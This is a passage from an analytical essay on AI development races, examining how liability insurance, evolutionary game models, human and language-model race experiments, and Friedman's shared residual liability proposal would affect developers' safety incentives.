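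He cites research that found that insurers with a monopoly spend more on prevention. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the insurance that nuclear plants must buy, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and bases premiums partly on the results.

The invented race suggests another advantage of a single insurer. When the runner-up overtakes, the expected payouts to it and to the former leader each rise by 0.06. An insurer that covers both developers would have to pay both claims, so it could raise the runner-up's premium by 0.12. The leader's safety would then rise to 0.52, higher than without any insurance, because the runner-up would now pay for danger that it used to ignore. A competing insurer that covered only the runner-up would have no reason to charge for the other developer's claim, so it could undercut this price by charging only the original 0.06,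 and safety would fall back to 0.4.

One danger of a monopoly is that the insurer could limit its clients' liability by keeping the whole industry's standards low, because courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. Trout expects such an insurer to bring careless companies up to the usual standard but to have little interest in raising that standard. Strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was negligent, would remove the motive to keep standards low.

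*The Dark Side of Insurance* raises the possibility that insurers encourage harmful behaviour because danger increases demand for cover. Other scholars dispute that this happens often. Making insurance compulsory would weaken the motive, because insurers would keep their customers even if the danger shrank.

### The record of cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking and computer failures is the closest existing test of these arguments, because the technology changes quickly and insurers cannot easily see how careful a client is. In 2025, the legal scholars Schwarcz and Wolff concluded from its record that liability insurers were unlikely to price AI risks in a way that rewards safety. Trout draws on the same record but is more optimistic.

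Cyber insurers have a good record on overall pricing. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion, respectively, but cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of that year's premiums in claims, less than in previous years. Claims rose sharply relative to premiums in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and the ratio later fell back.

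These figures show that insurers charged enough to cover the claims they had agreed to pay, but not that clients became harder to hack. Insurers also protected their profits by excluding many catastrophes. Trout acknowledges that accurate prices for the market as a whole are little evidence that each client's premium reflects its own precautions. But insurance can restore the safety level of 0.4 only if each developer's premium changes with its own precautions.

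Cyber insurers have made more progress with the conditions they attach to cover. They used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but many now scan their clients' systems continuously, partly with data from cloud companies. They have also agreed on minimum requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. An insurer can require this without calculating exactly how much it reduces the danger.

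A minimum safety requirement can make the race much safer. Suppose that developers need insurance to deploy their systems, and that insurers refuse anyone whose safety is below 0.3. The runner-up can then go no lower than 0.3, so the leader is secure at 0.5. The chance of disaster falls to 50 percent, even if both developers have the cushion of 0.3 and their premiums don't depend on safety at all. This assumes that insurers can verify the minimum and that none of them sells cover to a developer that falls short.

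However, cyber insurance has sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. In these cases, insurers provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company, since a written report could become evidence of negligence. Laws that require companies to disclose breaches have made this harder to do. A similar practice in AI could be especially harmful, because developers would lose information about how their systems fail.

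Cyber insurers have also struggled because one company's security affects another's. A company that strengthens its defences may divert attackers to other companies, and a careless supplier can expose a careful customer. This resembles the airline baggage problem, in which an insurer of both airlines would gain if both screened, while an insurer of only one would have the same weak incentive as its client. The insurers' difficulty is consistent with Trout's argument about divided insurance markets but does not prove it, since attackers' changing methods may also contribute.

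### What developers could buy in 2026

Many ordinary business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. A policy against professional errors might pay if an AI system gave a customer wrong information, and a general liability policy might pay if it caused an injury. Courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. Insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most AI losses seen so far.

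That was changing by January 2026. Trout reports that some insurers had started to exclude AI risks, while a few specialty insurers and start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and his own employer, were competing to provide dedicated cover or help price it.

Very little of this insurance covered catastrophes. Business policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payout for a single mistake, however many people sue over it. OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already faced, over harms much smaller than the catastrophes experts warn about.

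Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05 to 0.5 percent. He thinks that if a law required much more than $500 million of cover, insurers would probably not supply it without further government action.

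Even the largest corporations seem unable to buy more than about $20 billion of insurance cover in total. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price in November 2026. If its prize in the race were that large, $20 billion would be a cushion of less than 0.02. A cushion that size would lower the leader's safety in the invented race only from 0.4 to about 0.39, even if the premium did not depend on safety.

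Commercial insurance is thus too small to make a race between such companies much more dangerous, and the premiums on so little cover could not restrain them much. The conditions insurers attach could still make a difference, because a developer that needs the policy has reason to meet them however little the policy pays.

A bailout can be far larger than any insurance policy, and it usually comes without a premium or an inspection. If a government's promise of rescue were worth half the prize to the runner-up, the chance of disaster in the invented race would be 80 percent. Compensation funds can create a similar problem. The American oil spill fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

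### Losses that nobody can insure

Insurance works only if the insurer can still pay after the loss and someone is left to receive the money. Both conditions hold after a lawsuit or a brief computer failure, but they may not after a global catastrophe. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, while the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate.

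AI losses may also happen at the same time, because thousands of companies can depend on the same model. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* warns that one faulty update could cause many of them to make claims together. Pooling works best when few members have losses at once, so adding customers would give little protection against such a fault.

If the disaster destroys everything, the cushion is 0 under any contract, so insurance could not make a developer careless about extinction. It would not encourage care either, because no insurer expects to pay a claim for extinction and the premium therefore doesn't depend on that risk. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 billion insured loss and a separate 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The fair premium is $20 million, all of it for the insured loss, and halving the chance of extinction would not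 lower it.

Trout hopes that insurance would help indirectly, because precautions against catastrophes that leave survivors might also prevent extinction. This is plausible where both would have the same cause, such as a system that escapes its developer's control. But a developer seeking lower premiums would have reason to focus on the accidents that insurers charge for, and it might neglect some precautions that matter only for preventing extinction.

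He has also proposed that the government charge premiums for disasters too large for private insurers. For a disaster that left no one to compensate, the premium would in effect be a tax on danger, collected in advance. If each developer in the invented race paid 0.3 times the chance of disaster and received nothing afterwards, the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.52. But to set the premiums, the government would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

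## Evolutionary models and experiments on who bears the loss

In the models discussed so far, each developer works out its best response to its rivals. Real companies may simply copy whichever competitor seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory describes how strategies spread through this kind of imitation. Researchers have also paid people to play a version of the evolutionary AI race, so we can compare its predictions with how people behave.

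### A race in which developers copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that race in pairs. Each developer takes either every precaution or none. An unsafe developer moves v times as fast as a safe one, so it always beats a safe rival to the prize, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Two developers of the same kind finish together and split the prize. All developers also earn some income during the race, but in a short race the prize is much larger than that income.

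From time to time, a developer compares its results with another's. The better the other developer is doing, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Developers also occasionally switch strategies at random, so neither strategy disappears for good.

The model measures earnings per unit of time. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, explain that an unsafe developer needs only 1/v of the usual time to finish, so it collects prizes v times as fast. Take the prize as 1 and the time a safe developer needs for one race as the unit of time. The expected earnings are then

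safe against safe: 1/2

safe against unsafe: 0

unsafe against safe: (1 − p)v

unsafe against unsafe: (1 − p)v/2.

Developers do better if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe when 1/2 exceeds (1 − p)v/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/v.

Whether safety spreads is a different matter. In a population split evenly between the two kinds, a developer is as likely to meet one as the other. Safe developers then earn 1/4 on average and unsafe ones earn 3v(1 − p)/4. The safe ones do better when

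p > 1 − 1/(3v).

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) show in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that in a large population the same inequality determines which strategy is more likely to replace the other.

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, developers do best if all of them take the risk, and they do. Above 0.78, safety is better for all and spreads without help. Between the thresholds, safety is still better for all, but imitation leads the population away from it. The table shows why this happens at a risk of 0.6.

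| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer earns | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The unsafe strategy earns more against either kind of rival, so developers copy it until everyone earns 0.3 instead of 0.5.

A high enough risk restrains these developers even though they start level, because a developer can overtake only by accepting the whole risk p at once. In the basic race, level rivals cut their safety to zero in tiny steps.

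Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. Han and colleagues add a strategy that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, an approach that often sustains cooperation in other repeated games. By the time a developer using this strategy responds, its unsafe rival is already ahead, and from then on both move at the same speed.

### How far to trust the thresholds

The first threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a faster developer collects more prizes. That assumption fits a company that releases one product after another, but not a race to build a single technology first. If there is only one prize and finishing early has no other value, v no longer affects earnings. Safety is then better for all at any risk above 0, and it spreads when the risk is above 0.67, however fast the unsafe developers are.

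Even where that range exists, "everyone" means the developers, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the racers' average earnings and leave out harm to the public. This matters most for their advice on very long races, where income along the way outweighs the prize. Suppose two developers share an income of 4 in each step and precautions cost each safe developer 1. Two safe developers earn 1 each per step, and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each at risk p, so both earn more by being safe only when the risk is above 0.5. But the strategy that starts safe and then copies its rival spreads when the risk is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the developers are more careful than their own earnings justify, and Han and colleagues would encourage them to take more risk. A government that also counted harm to the public might reasonably refuse to do so.

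The thresholds also assume that every developer is equally likely to race every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulate networks in which a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. Unsafe play becomes less common in almost all conditions. Giving every developer the same small number of competitors makes hardly any difference, so the effect comes from some developers having more competitors than others.

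### Sharing the prize or cushioning the loss

Han and colleagues did not study prize sharing, but it fits easily into their model. Suppose a winner that avoids a setback passes a share q of the prize to the loser. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer now earns (1 − p)v(1 − q) and the safe rival earns (1 − p)vq. Ties stay as they were. In an evenly split population, safe developers do better when

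1/2 + (1 − p)vq > (1 − p)v(1 − q) + (1 − p)v/2,

which rearranges to

p > 1 − 1/(v(3 − 4q)).

With v at 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.67 if the winner passes on a quarter of the prize. If the winner passes on half, it falls to 0.33, which equals the first threshold, so the dilemma disappears. In the earlier example with a risk of 0.6, the winner would have to pass on one third.

A disaster cushion has the opposite effect. If outsiders pay a fraction c of what the unsafe developer loses in a setback, its expected loss shrinks as if the risk were p(1 − c). The second threshold therefore becomes

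(1 − 1/(3v))/(1 − c).

| Arrangement | Safety is better for all above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Winner passes on a quarter of the prize | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Winner passes on half of the prize | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Outsiders cover a fifth of the loss | 0.33 | 0.97 |

The first threshold stays at 0.33 because the last row includes the outsiders' payments as a cost. If the cushion is larger than about 0.22, safety cannot spread at any level of risk. A fair premium that rose with the developer's own risk would undo this damage and return the threshold to 0.78.

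Covering a developer's losses does more damage if its rival pays than if outsiders do. If each developer covers a tenth of the other's loss and has other money to pay with, safety spreads only above 0.90, compared with 0.86 if outsiders pay. If each covers a fifth, safety never spreads, because a careful developer that has already lost the prize must also pay for its reckless rival's setback.

Han and colleagues report that their results do not change if a setback also harms the other racers, whether equally or not. This is plausible when a safe developer competes with an unsafe one in a short race, because the safe developer loses the prize anyway and has little else to lose. The finding does not support cushions, because they reduce the unsafe developer's own loss.

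Han and colleagues also examine safe developers that slow themselves down to speed up other safe developers, for example by lending staff or exchanging knowledge. If help raises a developer's speed from 1 to 2 and slows the helper by 0.5, helpers can spread when the risk is above 0.67, the same threshold as when developers share a quarter of the prize. But a safe developer that accepts help and gives none does even better, so helpers stay rare. Helpers can still reduce unsafe play, because they displace unsafe developers before being displaced by safe developers that don't help.

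### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the model into an online game. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed it. Each participant ran an imaginary company and raced against one other participant. In each round, both saw the other's previous choice and progress, then simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved the company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Participants also earned a few points each round.

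| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, while losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner who chose unsafe half the time under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

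In this game, two players who always choose safe can expect 59 points each, while two who always choose unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the maximum risk. Mutual safety therefore earns more points when the maximum risk is above 13 percent, and the test for whether safety spreads puts that threshold at 66 percent. Of the three risk levels, recklessness earns more at 10 percent, the dilemma holds at 60 percent, and safety should spread at 90 percent.

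Fernández Domingos and Han compared the results with a fuller model that adds two copying strategies, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) gives this model's predictions at its main setting.

| Maximum risk | Predicted unsafe choices | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
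| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The prediction collapses at 90 percent because losing becomes safer than winning. Against a rival that always chooses unsafe, a player who also always chooses unsafe can expect only 6.8 points. A player who starts safe and then copies the rival can expect 16.6, because they stay half a step behind and never face the setback. At 60 percent, a player who matches the rival from the start can expect 27.2, which is better than falling behind.

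The participants showed no such collapse. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups and expected safer play at 90, but the two groups behaved almost identically. The only visible difference was the higher rate at 10 percent, where the model predicted almost no change. A noisier version of the model, with weaker imitation and more random switching, matches the data more closely, but the researchers chose its settings for that purpose.

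Even the difference at 10 percent is uncertain. The researchers added this group after seeing how the first participants behaved. In a simple comparison, it had significantly more unsafe play than the other two groups, but the difference was not significant in a regression that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group, though nationality did not significantly predict participants' choices.

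If developers respond as weakly to their own risk of ruin as the participants did, cushioning their losses might do less harm than the formula implies, and heavier penalties might do less good. But the participants were playing for a few pounds, and a company's directors would have far more time to calculate. The experiment is better evidence against the model's sharp thresholds than it is evidence of how companies respond to liability.

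### Copying and falling behind

Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles as a measure of their attitude to risk, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

Players' choices were more clearly linked to their rivals' behaviour. After a player had chosen safe, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, the figure fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs, though the adjustment could also hide genuine copying.

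The evidence for the effect in the title, falling behind, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, a player who was a full step behind had about a third higher odds of choosing unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. When a player had just chosen unsafe, the estimates suggested that being ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and do not establish cause and effect. A player's position also depends partly on earlier choices, since players get ahead by choosing unsafe development.

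These findings still suggest that if one developer's recklessness encourages another's, an agreement that visibly restrains the first could also make the second more careful. Changing the payoffs might then matter less than showing each developer that the other is complying.

### Language models in the same race

The first results give little reason to trust language models as substitutes for people, though they would be a cheap way to test many possible agreements. Pham and colleagues had several models play the race against copies of themselves. In a preliminary test, a small one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent.

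Pham and colleagues then told the same model eight different stories about the game without changing its rules. In a story about technology companies, the model never chose unsafe development at any of the three risk levels. In other stories, it chose unsafe development up to about a third of the time. They also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different play from an abstract description of the game when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. The model had also failed a comprehension test for these versions, so its choices are weak evidence of how anyone would weigh the risks.

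Seven newer models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. People varied much more from person to person than most of the models did from race to race, so a model with a similar average could still be a poor substitute for human participants.

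Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp change the theory predicts. It almost always chose unsafe development at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. But its average rate of unsafe choices, 33 percent, suggests that it had already switched to safe development at 60 percent risk, where the evolutionary model predicts almost universal unsafe play. Switching by then would make sense for a player that expected its rival to make the same choice, since mutual safety gives higher payoffs than mutual unsafe play once the risk exceeds 13 percent. The study does not show whether Claude reasoned this way.

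Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in a few words as having one of six attitudes to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with play. The result of a simulated test of an insurance scheme could therefore depend more on how researchers described the executives than on what the scheme paid.

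### Prize gaps and untested agreements

Laboratory tournaments provide more direct evidence about the gap between winning and losing. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise several experiments in which people took more risk when a contest was closer to winner-take-all, when they had little chance of winning, or when risk could improve their relative position. The first finding supports prize sharing, since a larger payment to the loser makes a contest less winner-take-all. Other studies found that the effect of competition on risk-taking varied with the rules and with the contestants' positions, gender and previous wins or losses.

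Unlike an AI race, these tournaments rarely involved repeated choices that both sped up a contestant's progress and added to the risk of a later setback. They therefore support the direction of the effect but cannot show how much of the prize developers would need to share.

No race experiment appears to have tested a sharing agreement. Neither the human participants nor the language models could divide the prize, buy insurance or pay for a rival's setback. Only winners could suffer a setback, whereas an AI disaster could also ruin the losers and people outside the race. Fernández Domingos and Han leave liability, commitments and a coordinated slowdown to future work.

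The closest theoretical study is a model, summarised by Han (2023) in *Evolutionary game theory*, in which companies choose whether to act independently or sign a binding agreement to be safe, with penalties only for signatories that break it. Such agreements can produce good results without restricting companies in races where taking risks is harmless. The agreement does not divide the prize or the losses, and the model assumes that somebody can enforce it.

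Small changes to the existing experiment would let it test prize sharing and cushions against losses. At the 60 percent risk level, giving the loser a quarter of the winner's 100 points would lower the risk threshold above which safe play spreads from 0.66 to 0.54, so the simple model would predict a switch from unsafe to safe play. At the 90 percent level, refunding 30 percent of whatever a winner lost would raise the threshold to 0.94 and should cause the opposite switch. Participants did not make the equally sharp switch that the model predicted between 60 and 90 percent, so they might not make these either.

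A fuller test would let players accept or refuse the agreement, with some deciding before the race and others after learning who was ahead. It would also help if other researchers ran it, because Han is an author of all the evolutionary models and both race experiments described here.

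## Making rivals pay for one another's accidents

In the race experiments, no player paid for a rival's setback. Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, would make AI companies pay for harm a competitor caused but could not afford to cover. He hopes this would compensate more victims and give rivals a reason to watch one another.

### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay for the full harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he loses everything he owns either way. In his model, an injurer chooses an amount of care that costs x and lowers the probability p(x) of an accident. If the accident does harm L, society does best when

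x + p(x)L

is as small as possible. An injurer with assets y, smaller than L, has no reason to look beyond what it can lose. If it is neutral about risk, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore takes too little care, and if it has very little to lose, it takes none.

Suppose a precaution costs $0.8 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 to 1 percent. It prevents $10 million of expected harm a year. But a company with assets of $50 million can lose no more than that, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $0.5 million a year, and the company skips it.

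The company might behave better if the law made it pay only for negligence. Once it took the precaution, it would owe nothing after an accident. Skipping the precaution would leave it with a 2 percent chance of losing $50 million, an expected loss of $1 million, so spending $0.8 million on the precaution would be worthwhile. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is less serious under negligence than under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts knowing what a reasonable precaution is, which is hard to judge in a technology as new as AI. A negligence rule also limits what rivals can share, because a company that met the standard owes nothing. Friedman acknowledges that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held AI companies liable.

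To see which developers are judgment-proof, Trout asked which could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. In 2025 he was unsure about OpenAI and thought Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might go bankrupt. Anthropic was valued at about $1.1 trillion in November 2026, which makes bankruptcy much less likely unless the accident that caused the liability also scared investors away.

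Larger disasters could still bankrupt any of the developers. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States more than a hundred times as much. Alphabet and Anthropic together were worth roughly $5 trillion in November 2026, less than a third of the pandemic's estimated cost, and much of that value might disappear after a catastrophe. Sharing the bill would therefore raise, but not remove, the limit on what victims could recover.

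Trout came to doubt that the industry's main problem is judgment-proofness, meaning that developers can't pay for all the harm they might cause. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but it fits the race experiment with human participants, who responded weakly to the risk of ruin. If he is right, larger bills alone would change little, and the case for Friedman's proposal rests mostly on what rivals would do to avoid those bills.

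Shavell discusses several remedies for judgment-proofness, including safety regulation, minimum assets, criminal penalties and compulsory insurance. Insurance works only if the insurer can observe how much care the insured party takes, a condition that Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also emphasises. Another remedy is to hold a second party liable too, as the law holds employers liable for their employees. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the degree that the second party has assets at stake and can control the injurer. A rival AI developer may have plenty of assets, but it has no authority over its competitor.

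### How the companies would divide the bill

Friedman takes his model from American insurance. If an insurer goes bankrupt, a state guaranty association collects money from the other insurers to pay the failed company's customers. In his version, the other frontier AI companies would pay the victims of a catastrophe.

Riskier companies would pay larger shares. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses a similar formula to set what banks pay.

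Suppose a company with $100 billion causes $500 billion of harm, and its four competitors have riskiness scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. They might split the remaining $400 billion in proportion to their scores, owing $160 billion, $120 billion, $80 billion and $40 billion. If the riskiest had halved its score to 2 beforehand, it would have owed $100 billion. With a 0.1 percent chance of such a disaster each year, the lower score would save it an expected $60 million a year.

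However, the measures Friedman mentions reflect a company's size better than how careful it is. A company could lower its score by training smaller models, but not by testing them more thoroughly. The formula would discourage growth, which might slow the race. But two companies of the same size would pay the same share even if only one was careful.

The rule also needs a point at which rivals start to pay. Friedman's simplest option is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay only after the responsible company has paid everything it can. He worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or hand its staff and technology to a less scrupulous owner. Rivals could therefore start paying earlier, for example once damages passed a fixed sum. To preserve the responsible company's incentive to be careful, he suggests treating the rivals' payments as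 a loan it would have to repay.

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman expects the threat of these payments to change how rivals treat one another. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or form a mutual insurer that gives more cover to members who take more precautions. Many of the largest American law firms already insure one another through mutuals, although they compete for clients. AI companies would also gain from giving away tools that keep AI systems under control, because rivals that used the tools would be less likely to cause a disaster that the others had to help pay for. Friedman leaves the choice of method to the companies because he thinks they know more than regulators and can act faster.

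His answer to the worry about moral hazard is that a judgment-proof company already takes risks at the expense of its victims, who can do little to stop it. His rule would shift part of that expense to competitors, who understand the technology. The more reckless they thought a company had become, the more reason they would have to restrain it.

### Shared liability in the basic race

The basic race leaves nobody with anything after a disaster, so it has to change slightly before liability can matter. Suppose that each developer also owns assets outside the race, and that a disaster destroys the prize but not those assets. A developer pays A if its own system causes the disaster and R if its rival's system does, both as fractions of the prize. The runner-up can then expect

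overtaking: (s − Δ) − (1 − s + Δ)A

staying behind: s(1 − e) − (1 − s)R.

The leader's safety is the level at which the two are equal:

s = [Δ(1 + A) + A − R]/[e + A − R].

The table applies this formula to the invented race, with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5.

| The developer that causes the disaster pays | Its rival pays | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
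| 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

Ordinary liability makes the race much safer, but making developers also pay for a rival's accidents reverses part of the gain. With ordinary liability alone, the leader can hold its safety at 0.8 because the runner-up expects a payoff of 0.4 whether it overtakes or stays behind. If the runner-up must also pay 0.5 for the leader's disaster, staying behind is worth only 0.3, because the leader's system has a 20 percent chance of failing. Overtaking is still worth 0.4. The runner-up therefore overtakes, and precautions fall until the leader's safety is 0.6.

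Under shared liability, the runner-up has to pay for a disaster whether it wins or loses, so it has less reason to let its rival win. Friedman quotes Elon Musk giving a similar reason for hurrying. Musk said he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that they would arrive with or without him: "So you can either be a spectator or a participant." Shared liability would strengthen that reason by making it more expensive to stay out of the race.

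The rule still leaves the race safer than it would be with no liability, as long as the responsible company pays everything it can before its rivals pay anything. Under that condition, a developer never owes more for a rival's disaster than for an equally harmful one of its own.

This guarantee no longer holds if rivals start paying before the responsible developer has exhausted its assets. In both the third and fifth rows of the table, victims receive 0.8 times the value of the prize. In the third row, the responsible developer pays all its assets of 0.5 and its rival pays the remaining 0.3. In the fifth, the responsible developer pays only 0.3 and its rival pays 0.5. The chance of disaster rises from 29 to 80 percent, higher than without any liability, because the runner-up now pays less for a disaster it causes than for one its rival causes. Requiring the responsible developer to repay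 its rivals would correct this, but only if it survived long enough to do so.

Victims may gain from shared liability even if it makes disasters more likely. Suppose the harm equals the value of the prize. Ordinary liability leaves half of the harm unpaid, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent, so victims' expected unpaid loss is 0.1 times the value of the prize. Under shared liability, both developers pay half the value of the prize, and victims recover everything. If the harm is twice the value of the prize, the expected unpaid loss is 0.3 under ordinary liability and 0.4 under shared liability, because the extra money no longer makes up for the extra disasters. These figures overstate the benefit of shared liability to victims, since money does not undo deaths.

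The calculation leaves out the monitoring on which Friedman's argument depends, but it does confirm that shared liability would make the runner-up care more about the leader's precautions. If the runner-up stays behind, an increase of 0.1 in the leader's safety is worth 0.05 to the runner-up without shared liability, and 0.10 if the runner-up would have to pay 0.5 for the leader's accident. But the runner-up could also respond by overtaking, which doesn't require the leader's consent.

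Monitoring would help only if the rivals stopped each other from cutting precautions too far. When both developers pay 0.5, the runner-up's safety level is 0.4. If inspectors could enforce a minimum of 0.6, the leader would be secure at 0.8, its level under ordinary liability. A minimum of 0.8 would let the leader take full precautions. Inspections that only confirmed what the developers were already doing would leave the leader's safety at 0.6.

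### Teams and mutual insurance

Watching a rival costs money, but it benefits everyone who might have to pay for the rival's accidents. Bengt Holmström analysed this kind of situation in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In his model, each member of a team chooses how much effort to make, nobody else can observe that effort, and the members divide the joint result among themselves.

If member i receives a fraction bᵢ of each extra dollar the team earns, it works until

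bᵢ × the extra result = the extra cost.

The team does best if each member works until the extra result equals the extra cost, which requires each member's fraction bᵢ to be 1. But the members can divide only what they earn, so their fractions add up to 1. Therefore, no way of dividing the result can give all of them the right incentive.

AI developers would face this problem if they inspected one another. Suppose an inspection programme costs $30 million a year and lowers the expected payments of four rivals by $25 million each. None would pay for the programme alone, although together they would gain $70 million.

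Holmström's solution is to let total payments differ from the total gain or loss. If an accident cost $10 billion, each of five developers could pay the full $10 billion, and the government would keep whatever remained after compensating the victims. Every developer would then count the whole cost of an accident when deciding how much to spend on preventing it. But the group would need $50 billion to pay for $10 billion of harm, so this solution fails for disasters too large for the companies to pay for. Whoever kept the surplus would also profit from accidents.

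The theorem applies best to the inspections in Friedman's proposal. Developers could overcome the problem there by agreeing to share the cost of an inspectorate, which is easier when there are few of them. The theorem does not apply to every part of the proposal, because courts may be able to tell whose system caused a catastrophe, and that company pays first.

In *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991), Richard Arnott and Joseph Stiglitz examine what happens when people who might monitor one another also insure one another. They start from an insurer that cannot see how careful its customers are and leaves them with part of any loss. Families or friends may then agree to cover that part for one another. Whether this helps depends on how much they can see of one another's care.

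Suppose two friends each face a possible loss of 100, and a precaution that costs 4 lowers its chance from 20 to 10 percent. An insurer covers half the loss. The precaution saves each friend 10 percent of the remaining 50, which is 5, so both take it. If they then try to protect each other by splitting any remaining loss equally, the precaution saves its buyer only 2.5, so neither takes it. Once the insurer raises its premium to match the higher risk, each friend's expected cost, including the premium, rises from 14 to 20.

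If each friend can see whether the other took the precaution, they can make their help conditional on it. Both then keep taking it, and both have better protection. Arnott and Stiglitz conclude that mutual insurance can be useful if its members observe one another well, but harmful if they know no more than the insurer does.

The mutual insurer that Friedman imagines might likewise make its members safer if they could check each other's precautions and refuse to cover careless members. Otherwise, it would weaken whatever deterrence the law had created.

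A mutual might also prevent mistakes unrelated to incentives. Trout points to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the chance of a harmful act grows with the number of well-meaning people who can each act alone. If five developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a dangerous system as safe, the chance that at least one released it would be 41 percent. If release required a majority of the five, the chance would be less than 1 percent. Trout notes that members of a mutual elect its board, which would give rivals something close to a vote on each other's behaviour. These figures assume that developers make mistakes independently, but developers who use the same tests may all miss the same danger.

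### Nuclear operators before and after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators have been liable for one another's accidents since the 1970s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what they owe, the damaged plant's private insurance now pays the first $500 million. The owners of all large reactors then pay equal shares of any further damages, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

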